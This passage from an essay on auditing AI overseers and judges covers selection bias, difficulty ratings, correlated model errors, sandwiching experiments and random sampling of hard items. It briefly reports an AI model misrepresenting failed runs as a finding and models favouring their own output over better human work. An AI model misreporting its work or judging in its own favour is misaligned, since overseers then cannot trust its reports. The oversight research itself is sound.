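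The assumption that the overseer is right at least half the time may not hold on hard cases. Zhou and colleagues found judges that did worse than chance on hard reasoning problems. A tester could test this assumption by showing the overseer the most convincing wrong answers available. An overseer that accepts most of them might well fall below 50% accuracy on real frontier work, depending on how much of that work is wrong.

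The last two rows need a direct test, in which the tester draws unchecked frontier items at random and establishes the correct answer to every one, however much work that takes. If the overseer judged 27 of 50 such items correctly, its estimated accuracy would be 54%, with a margin of about 14 points, so even the weaker claim of 70% or more would be very hard to defend. The test fails if the tester gives up on the most difficult of the 50, because the remaining sample then has the selection bias the test was meant to detect.

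*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) sets limits of this kind for selective labels, such as loan repayments. One source of limits is a substitute outcome available for everyone, such as default on another loan. For an AI that reviews code, the substitute might be whether someone later had to undo the change. The tester can measure how closely the substitute tracks the truth on checked items, though the link may be weaker on the rest.

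Randomly assigning cases to checkers can also narrow the limits on the overseer's accuracy. Suppose a company assigns frontier items to expert checkers at random. One checker settles only 2% of the items assigned to them, and the overseer is right on 80% of those. A more persistent checker settles 40%, and the overseer is right on 65% of those. Because of the random assignment, the overseer's accuracy should be about the same on both full sets of items, so the second checker's narrower limits, 26% to 86%, apply to the whole stratum. A tester can partly check whether the sets are comparable by seeing if they have similar lengths, topics and producers. If the two checkers' limits did not overlap, at least one assumption would have to be wrong.

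Rambachan and colleagues also ask how large the difference between observed and unobserved cases must be to overturn a conclusion, and they call this the breakdown level. In the example, a company might want frontier accuracy of at least 70%. The 80% score meets that standard unless the overseer does more than 10.2 points worse on unchecked items than on checked ones. The company can ask whether a difference of that size is plausible. The actual difference in the example is about 25.5 points.

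Some conclusions hold whatever the missing answers are. Liu and colleagues show that a tester can sometimes prove one decision algorithm better than another for every possible set of missing outcomes. Similarly, if two overseers give different verdicts on only 60 of 1,000 frontier items, their accuracy can differ by at most six percentage points. Even without knowing how accurate either overseer is, a tester can therefore learn that the more expensive one would bring little improvement.

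### Rating difficulty without answers

The calculations so far take the three strata as given, but in practice the tester has to create them. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) points out that expert ratings of difficulty are expensive and mainly reflect what people find hard. Asking a model costs less but is also unreliable. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that models were poor at predicting which exam questions students would find hard. Larger models' estimates were not reliably closer to the students' experience, and tended to agree with each other instead.

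Zhou and colleagues, who rated problems by how often models solved them, also tried a measure that needs no answers. They had a small model attempt each problem eight times and measured how much its final answers varied. If a share *p*ⱼ of *K* attempts gives answer *j*, the difficulty is

−Σ *p*ⱼ log *p*ⱼ / log *K*.

This measure is 0 if all eight answers are the same, 1 if all eight are different, and about 0.33 if they split evenly between two answers. Zhou and colleagues found the same trends when they repeated their analysis of problem difficulty with it. The measure can't be applied directly to a proof, which has no final answer to compare. It also describes only the problem, while the overseer's catch rate depends heavily on the producer as well. A tester normally knows who the producer was, so they can also sort by producer without known answers.

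Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, tested how well signals from a single model track a problem's difficulty, which they defined as the share of a group of other models that got the problem wrong. They used 500 problems from each of two mathematics collections. Changes in the model's answer when the problem was reworded had a rank correlation with difficulty of 0.56 in one collection and 0.53 in the other. Solution length correlated about as strongly. The model's uncertainty about each successive word had correlations of only 0.26 and 0.24.

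Difficulty also depended on which models the researchers used. When they split their eight reference models into two groups of four, the groups' difficulty rankings correlated at 0.85 in one collection and 0.52 in the other.

A correlation of 0.55 leaves a lot of items in the wrong stratum. If difficulty and the rating both followed bell curves, only a little over a third of the truly hardest tenth would be in the tenth with the highest ratings. This matters because misplaced easy items also have more known answers. Suppose a tester's "frontier" stratum contains 1,000 items, of which 400 really are frontier items, 400 are hard and 200 are routine. With the checkabilities in the three-group example, the known answers would be:

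| True group | Items in the "frontier" stratum | Known answers | Overseer's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 400 | 8 | 55% |
| Hard | 400 | 120 | 80% |
| Routine | 200 | 160 | 95% |
| All | 1,000 | 288 | 73% |

The overseer is right on 73% of the items in this stratum but on about 88% of those with known answers, because only 8 of the 288 known answers are for true frontier items. A poor difficulty rating can therefore create selection within a stratum even if the checkable items in each true difficulty group are typical of that group. Seeing 288 known answers, the tester might also believe that the frontier was well covered.

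### When the overseer is confidently wrong

A difficulty rating based on uncertainty places a hard question among the easy ones when a model consistently gives the same wrong answer. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, collected 50 answers to each of many graduate-level science questions from several models. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the questions, and its most common answer was wrong on 48% of those. A tester who sorted the questions by self-agreement would have put them in the "easy" group, even though the model was right on only about half of them.

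A stratified audit could still expose this particular failure, because the questions had an answer key. A random sample of the "easy" stratum would have shown an accuracy of about 52%. But a tester who trusts the rating and checks mainly the items where the model seems unsure, instead of taking that sample, will miss the confident errors.

Consistency can also mislead when a model knows how to solve the problem. Bao and colleagues describe a model that answered an easy algebra problem wrongly but answered all seven rewordings of it correctly. The seven answers agreed, so the measure of inconsistency was zero. An overseer judging the original answer would face an error that no rating of the problem could predict.

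Comparing different models helps with errors they do not share. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had a second model read the first model's answer and measured how low a probability it assigned to the wording. They scored this signal by the chance that it is higher for a random wrong answer than for a random right one, so 0.5 is guessing. On general-knowledge exam questions, the signal averaged 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. But for one pair of models with nearly equal accuracy on a trivia test, it scored 0.42, worse than guessing, while the first model's own uncertainty scored 0.85. Gorbett and Jana conclude that the signal disappears when the second model shares the first one's failures.

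Models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the whole panel can have agreed on a wrong answer on at most 1.6%. Flagging a question as difficult whenever a large panel disagreed at all would have caught nearly every question that the majority vote got wrong, but it would also have flagged many that most of the models got right.

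That result comes from questions that most of the models could answer, and a panel would presumably unanimously choose a wrong answer more often on frontier work. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined six science problems on which four models agreed on an answer that was marked wrong. Two of the answers were right but in a different format. On the other four problems, the models made the same mistake for the same reason, such as relying on a shared convention.

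Choosing models from different companies may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which studied AI judges, found that errors were about as correlated between providers as within one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer agreed more often when both were wrong, but also that more accurate models had more correlated errors. As models improve, their agreement may therefore become a weaker sign that an item is easy.

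Confident errors can bias a stratified audit even if it includes the easy-looking items. In the three-group example, the overseer makes 450 errors on frontier items. Suppose 300 of these look so convincing that they are always rated routine, but they remain as hard to check as other frontier items. The audit would then give an accuracy of about 95% for the routine stratum, because only about six of the 300 have known answers. The frontier stratum would score 79% because most of its errors had been moved out of it, and the overall figure would be 89.3%.

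These figures are almost the same as in the earlier case, in which the checkable frontier items were easier than the rest, so the tester could not tell from the scores which problem had occurred. More answers from the frontier stratum would fix the earlier problem but not this one, which requires a random sample of routine-looking items with ground truth for every item.

### Stratified estimators for AI judges

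When human labels are scarce, a tester can combine a small human-labeled sample with an AI judge's verdicts on a much larger one. Judges are more reliable on some kinds of work than on others, so correcting their verdicts with one pair of error rates for everything can be inaccurate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the rates separately in each stratum.

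Their method sorts a model's outputs into equal-sized strata by the judge's confidence. In each stratum, it jointly estimates the share of outputs that are bad, the judge's catch rate, and the share of good outputs the judge wrongly rejects. It uses the human labels to limit the estimates of the judge's two rates to plausible ranges, which narrow as labels accumulate. It then weights each stratum's share of bad outputs by the stratum's size and adds up the results.

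In a test on unsafe chatbot answers, the stratified method reduced mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative, with the largest reduction when there were the fewest labels. A 30% reduction makes the typical error about 16% smaller. The version without strata reduced mean squared error by about 9%, so most of the improvement came from letting the judge's reliability vary between strata.

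Sorting by difficulty makes the estimate more precise, but it doesn't correct for people having labeled the easier outputs in each stratum. Shen and colleagues assume that the human-labeled outputs are a random sample of the same work as the rest. If people labeled the easier outputs instead, the estimated catch rate would be too high and the method would hold the estimate near the wrong value. Shen and colleagues prove, for a simplified version with fixed rates, that an error in the assumed rates causes a bias that more data does not remove. When 10% of outputs are bad, a one-point error in the rate of wrongful rejection causes nine times as much bias as a one-point error in the catch rate.

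Using an AI judge may not even reduce the number of human labels needed. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* compared using human labels to calibrate a judge with using them to check answers directly. The comparison favored the judge by assuming that its verdicts were free and that the tester could easily find the right mix of correct and wrong answers to label. Even so, the judge required fewer labels in only 6 of 56 pairings of judge and producer on one exam, and in none on another. Here too, a judge can have high overall accuracy but a low catch rate. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers, its verdicts were right 84% of the time, but calibrating it would have taken about four times as many labels as checking the answers directly.

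Errors in expert labels raise a similar difficulty. The same paper shows how to correct a stratified audit for these errors, but the method assumes that people err at the same rates in every stratum. That assumption is least likely to hold at the frontier, where experts also struggle. Stratification can correct a test's mix of items and reveal a weakness that the average hides. But a trustworthy figure for the frontier still requires correct verdicts on a random sample of its items, including those a tester would normally set aside as too hard to settle.

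## Can true answers be obtained for the hardest items?

There are four main ways to get correct verdicts on items that an overseer finds hard. A tester can pick an overseer who knows less than the available experts, wait until events settle the matter, spend far more on each item, or have a computer check a formal proof. Each lets a test include items that a cheaper test would leave out, but none works for every hard item.

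### Judges who know less than the experts

In sandwiching, the tester makes items hard by weakening the overseer. Ajeya Cotra proposed the idea in 2021, and Bowman and colleagues turned it into an experimental procedure:

1. Researchers choose a task on which an AI model does better than most people but worse than experts.
2. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model. They may not consult experts or anything experts have written.
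3. The non-experts stop when they are convinced that they have succeeded.
4. Experts check the results.
5. The researchers improve the method and repeat the process, looking for one that works the first time, without correction from experts.

The non-experts are in the position everyone would be in if AI systems knew more than any expert, except that in the experiment somebody can tell them when they are wrong.

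The 2022 experiment was a simplified version. Participants chatted with a model about multiple-choice questions, 100 in each condition, and an answer key replaced the experts.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts or unhurried readers (earlier estimates) | 90% | 93.5% |

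The answer key was also needed to detect overconfidence. When the participants' combined answer had the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right only 81% of the time on exam questions and 88% on reading.

The next experiment of this kind was less encouraging. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each person answered four two-option questions, which the researchers had chosen so that the model's answer was right on exactly three. They told participants that the model was right most of the time. People scored 55% before consulting the model and 71% afterward, below the 75% they would have scored by copying its answers.

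Each participant faced exactly one wrong answer from the model, so the published figures can also be used to calculate a catch rate. Participants reached the right answer in 72 of those 192 cases, or 37.5%. On the other 576 questions, they agreed with the model's correct answer about 82% of the time. The 37.5% figure overstates the catch rate, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model supported the right answer during the conversation.

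Half the participants first read arguments from the model for both options. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong but did not clearly improve their overall accuracy.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed the data from the 2022 experiment. On the exam questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. The participants may have answered the questions they knew and copied the model on the rest. A rough calculation shows that this could explain their whole gain from the model's help. Someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses among four options on the others will score about 57%, as the participants did alone. If, instead of guessing, that person copies a model that is right 57% of the time, the score rises to about 75.5%, almost exactly what the participants scored with help. They may not have worked this way, but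 because they could have, their success is weak evidence that they could spot the model's errors.

The main doubt about sandwiching is whether a novice's mistakes resemble those of an expert at the expert's own limit. A novice usually lacks knowledge that somebody else has, whereas an expert at the edge of a field may lack knowledge that nobody has, or may share a false assumption with everyone who could correct it. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light waves. A well-trained physicist could still have approved a paper about the aether in 1880.

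Some weaknesses probably carry over from novices to experts. Experts may also defer to a system that is usually right, so if a method fails to prevent deference among novices, there is reason to doubt it will do so among experts. The catch rate is much less likely to carry over. A tester could look for a trend by giving the same items to undergraduates, doctoral students and specialists, using answers from the best people in the field. If all three groups missed the same kinds of error, it would be more plausible that the best people miss them too, though this is still extrapolation.

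Sandwiching uses only items that experts can settle. It can therefore test an AI judge or a junior reviewer on items at the limit of their ability, but for the most capable overseers available it provides only a set of substitute items. Waiting, costly review and formal checking can sometimes provide true answers to the hardest items themselves.

### Answers that arrive later

Many items are hard to check only at first. A forecast can be checked after the date it covers, a program once people have used it, and the predictions in a business plan a year later. The tester saves the overseer's verdicts with their dates and scores them once the answers are known.

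Testers can shorten the wait for true answers by using research completed after a model's training cutoff. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using the records of a finished project, such as meeting notes, intermediate documents and code, to measure how well an AI agent continues the work compared with the people who did it. A tester could adapt this by showing an overseer a conclusion the team reached halfway through the project and asking whether it would hold up. The later records would often contain the answer.

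*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which AI agents tried to invent a machine learning technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. Their best attempts achieved 15% of the paper's performance gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments. The same material could test an overseer, which would read an agent's report and judge whether the technique performed as well as the published one. The measured gains would provide the ground truth, so nobody would have to follow the agent's reasoning.

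This shortcut leaves out research that nobody finished. Published projects also tend to be the ones that worked, so an overseer that approves most ideas will look more accurate on them than on a typical mix of good and bad ideas.

With ordinary waiting, the score can change as slower answers come in. Suppose, for illustration, that an overseer judges 100 items:

| When the answer arrives | Items | Overseer was right on |
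|---|---|---|
| Within six months | 60 | 51 (85%) |
| Between six months and two years | 20 | 13 (65%) |
| Not within two years | 20 | Unknown |

The tester would report an accuracy of 85% after six months and 80% after two years. The drop suggests that the last 20 items may be harder still. A tester who publishes the 85% figure and never updates it will overstate the overseer's accuracy.

An outcome can also be a poor guide to whether a verdict was correct, because a sound plan may fail through bad luck. If a forecaster gives each of 100 events a 70% chance and 70 of them happen, the forecasts were perfectly calibrated, but a tester who counted every event that didn't happen as a mistake would report 70% accuracy. Verdicts about uncertain events have to be scored in groups, by comparing the stated chances with how often the events occurred.

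Sometimes the overseer's verdict prevents anyone from learning the true answer. If a company drops a plan because the overseer rejected it, nobody finds out whether the plan would have worked. Similarly, when a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody finds out what the defendant would have done if released.

Other items may never resolve. Experts can disagree for years about whether a research program is promising, without any event that settles the dispute. In AI safety, waiting to find out whether an overseer's verdict was wrong can also be dangerous, because the answer could come as the disaster the overseer was supposed to prevent. Bowkis and colleagues point out that developers cannot safely put an AI system in a position to do serious harm just to see whether it misbehaves.

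### More expert time for each item

In most tests of overseers, experts spend a few minutes or hours on each item. With a larger budget, several experts can judge the same work independently, take weeks over it, discuss their disagreements and repeat the experiments it relies on.

Epoch AI has carefully graded AI models' attempts at its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks in areas such as graphic design, data analysis and research planning. Each model received about as much background as a new employee and had one attempt at each task, without human help. This produced at most 66 pieces of work, a small number compared with automatically graded tests.

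The two best models met 65% of the requirements that the group would apply to an employee's work. Hong and colleagues describe one pilot experiment with a mistake that a hurried reader could easily miss. GPT-6 Astra set the tested models' output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. To catch this, a reviewer has to ask why the runs failed, instead of only checking that the report describes them correctly.

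In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six newer models met the employee standard on any task. On this hand-graded, realistic work, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, which averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of many benchmarks.

The models also preferred their own output to better human work. A manager who let a model choose between its own draft and an employee's might end up with the worse one. The researchers could detect this oversight failure only because they had human work on the same tasks and had judged its quality separately. A test in which the model judged only work by others would not reveal it.

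Epoch's staff still do its tasks regularly, so they can both do the work and recognize when it is good. Epoch has also removed the chart-making task that it now partly automates, which tilts the remaining set toward tasks that AI still fails. Some of the standards are partly matters of taste. Any competent researcher would object to the misread failures in the pilot experiment, but another organization might have accepted the chart that Epoch considered cluttered.

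Experts can give opinions on a much larger scale if they do not have to establish the truth. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports a survey that invited the scientists behind 121,640 recent preprints to rate AI-generated ideas based on their own papers. 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings, which covered how likely each idea was to be true. AI judges agreed only weakly with them. Better-qualified raters would be hard to find, but their estimates of whether an idea is true are still predictions. The scientists also favored ideas that resembled their own, so some of the disagreement may reflect their preferences rather than the AI judges' errors. Those who replied may also differ from those who did not.

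Adding experts helps less if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each expert is right on 80% of items and the majority decides. The second column of the table is for experts who err independently. The third is for experts who are all wrong on the same 15% of items and err independently on the rest.

| Experts | Majority is right, independent errors | Majority is right, shared blind spot |
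|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 84.2% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 84.8% |

If the experts share a blind spot, adding more of them cannot raise the figure above 85%. Their agreement does not reveal the blind spot, because they also agree on the items they all get wrong. The near-unanimous pass-or-fail verdicts of First Proof's referees are therefore reassuring only to the extent that the referees did not share a blind spot.

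Replication can expose a shared mistake because it produces new evidence. A vote among physicists in 1880 would probably have endorsed the aether. According to Bowkis and colleagues, scientists gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiments of 1887 and Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity. They add that repeated testing corrects errors less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are hard to verify with confidence.

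Extra time doesn't help much if the reviewer can't use it well. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people researched an AI model's answers online, some with guidance from the model on how to do it. Both groups became more confident in the answers afterward, even when the answers were wrong.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Once people or AI systems have translated a proof into a formal language such as Lean, software can check it, no matter how long or subtle it is.

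The largest example is a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which Axiom Math, an AI company, announced in October 2026 in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*. The classification lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, the structures mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, produced the computer-checked version in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

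This project also checks the work of human referees, years later. Each error it finds in a published argument is one that the referees missed or did not get corrected. But the theorem turned out to be true, and most of the errors were minor, which is evidence against the claim that expert judgment must fail on very long and difficult proofs. However, mathematicians have had decades to study this theorem and repair its proof, so an ordinary paper refereed by two people may well be less reliable.

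The audit cannot measure the referees' catch rate, because authors fix the errors that referees catch before the paper appears. Suppose authors submit 1,000 lemmas, 100 of them flawed, and referees catch 70 of the flawed ones. The authors repair those, and 30 flawed lemmas reach print. The same number would reach print if only 40 lemmas had been flawed and the referees had caught 10. A formal check of the published papers would find 97% of the lemmas sound in both cases, though the catch rate was 70% in the first and 25% in the second. To measure the catch rate, a tester would have to formalize the submitted manuscripts and compare the errors with the referees' reports.

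The audit can also miss some published errors. If the formal proof avoids a flawed lemma, nobody has to discover that the lemma is wrong.

Formal checking works only for claims that can be stated precisely in a formal language. Bowkis and colleagues call tasks with clear standards of success, such as proving a theorem, "crisp". Judging whether we can learn much about one AI model's safety from an experiment on another is not a crisp task. A researcher could formalize the experiment's statistics, but not the judgment that the two models are similar enough.

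Even in mathematics, people have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, which matters more when the underlying concepts are complicated. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, reports that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version of an AI-made proof about Yang–Mills theory, which describes forces between subatomic particles. The 1,147-page written version had not been released. A computer can check the steps of such a proof without the written version, but people must judge whether the formal definitions capture the physics.

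Formal checking also tends to settle correct proofs more easily than flawed ones. A successful translation shows that the theorem is true, but if the translation is unfinished, the proof may be wrong or the translators may just need more time. An overseer that accepts 90% of correct proofs and catches 50% of flawed ones has a true accuracy of 70% on a set of 40 proofs, half of them correct. If formalization confirms 16 of the correct proofs but finds the flaw in only 6 of the others, the overseer's expected accuracy on the 22 settled proofs is about 79%. Reporting the acceptance rate and the catch rate separately avoids this error, provided the settled proofs of each kind are no easier to judge than the unsettled ones.

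### Drawing the sample before looking for answers

Waiting, costly review and formal checking leave different items unanswered, so a tester can resolve more items by using all of them. But the result will still be biased if the tester chooses the items because they look checkable. The remedy is to choose at random first and look for answers afterward:

1. List every frontier item that the overseer judged in a given period, whether or not anyone knows how to check it.
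2. Save the overseer's verdicts and draw a random sample from the list.
3. Decide how much time and money to spend on an item before giving up. The limit must not depend on the overseer's verdict.
4. Pursue every item in the sample, using whichever method suits it.
5. Report how many items remain unresolved, along with the accuracy on the others.

Suppose a tester draws 50 frontier items and resolves 35 of them:

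| Source of the answer | Items | Overseer was right on |
|---|---|---|
| Formal checking | 5 | 5 |
| Later events | 10 | 9 |
| Expert panels and replication | 20 | 14 |
| All resolved items | 35 | 28 (80%) |
| Unresolved | 15 | Unknown |

The overseer's accuracy on the resolved items is 80%. If it was wrong on all 15 unresolved items, its accuracy on the full sample is 28 out of 50, or 56%. If it was right on all of them, its accuracy is 43 out of 50, or 86%. The tester can calculate these worst-case bounds only because the sample was fixed in advance and still includes the unresolved items.

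A tester who replaced each unresolved item with a checkable one would probably report about 40 out of 50. That is also 80%, but the results would look complete, and readers couldn't tell that 15 harder items had been dropped. Researchers often make such replacements for innocent reasons, such as a missing file or an expert who cannot reach a verdict. Publishing the list of sampled items before checking begins makes replacements much easier to notice.

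Each additional answer narrows the range by two percentage points, whether or not the overseer judged that item correctly. If the tester resolves five more items, of which the overseer judged two correctly, the range becomes 60% to 80%. With 15 of 50 items unresolved, the missing answers contribute more to the uncertainty than chance in the draw does. Chance widens the limits to roughly 42% and 96%, and drawing 100 items while resolving the same share would narrow them only to roughly 46% and 93%. A tester with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between drawing more items and working harder on those already drawn.

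The range is wide but can still support a decision. A company that requires 70% accuracy on frontier work needs 35 correct verdicts out of 50. The overseer already has 28, so it would meet the standard in this sample if it was right on at least 7 of the 15 unresolved items. In the table, the overseer was right on 70% of the items that needed expert panels or replication, and the unresolved ones are probably harder. If it was right on 50% of those, its accuracy on the whole sample would be about 71%, just above the requirement.

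The tester should also report why each item remains unresolved. Some may need only another year or a larger budget. Others may have no agreed standard of correctness, so further spending may produce more opinions but no answer. If the tester believes such items have no correct verdict, a written rule should exclude them from the list before the draw. Excluding them afterward would let the tester discard any item that proved too difficult.

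*UQ*, the study of unsolved Stack Exchange questions, followed part of this procedure by reporting how many of the accepted answers nobody had checked. But the checking focused on accepted answers. Checking a random sample of all 4,000 answers would also have shown roughly how many of the rejected ones were correct.
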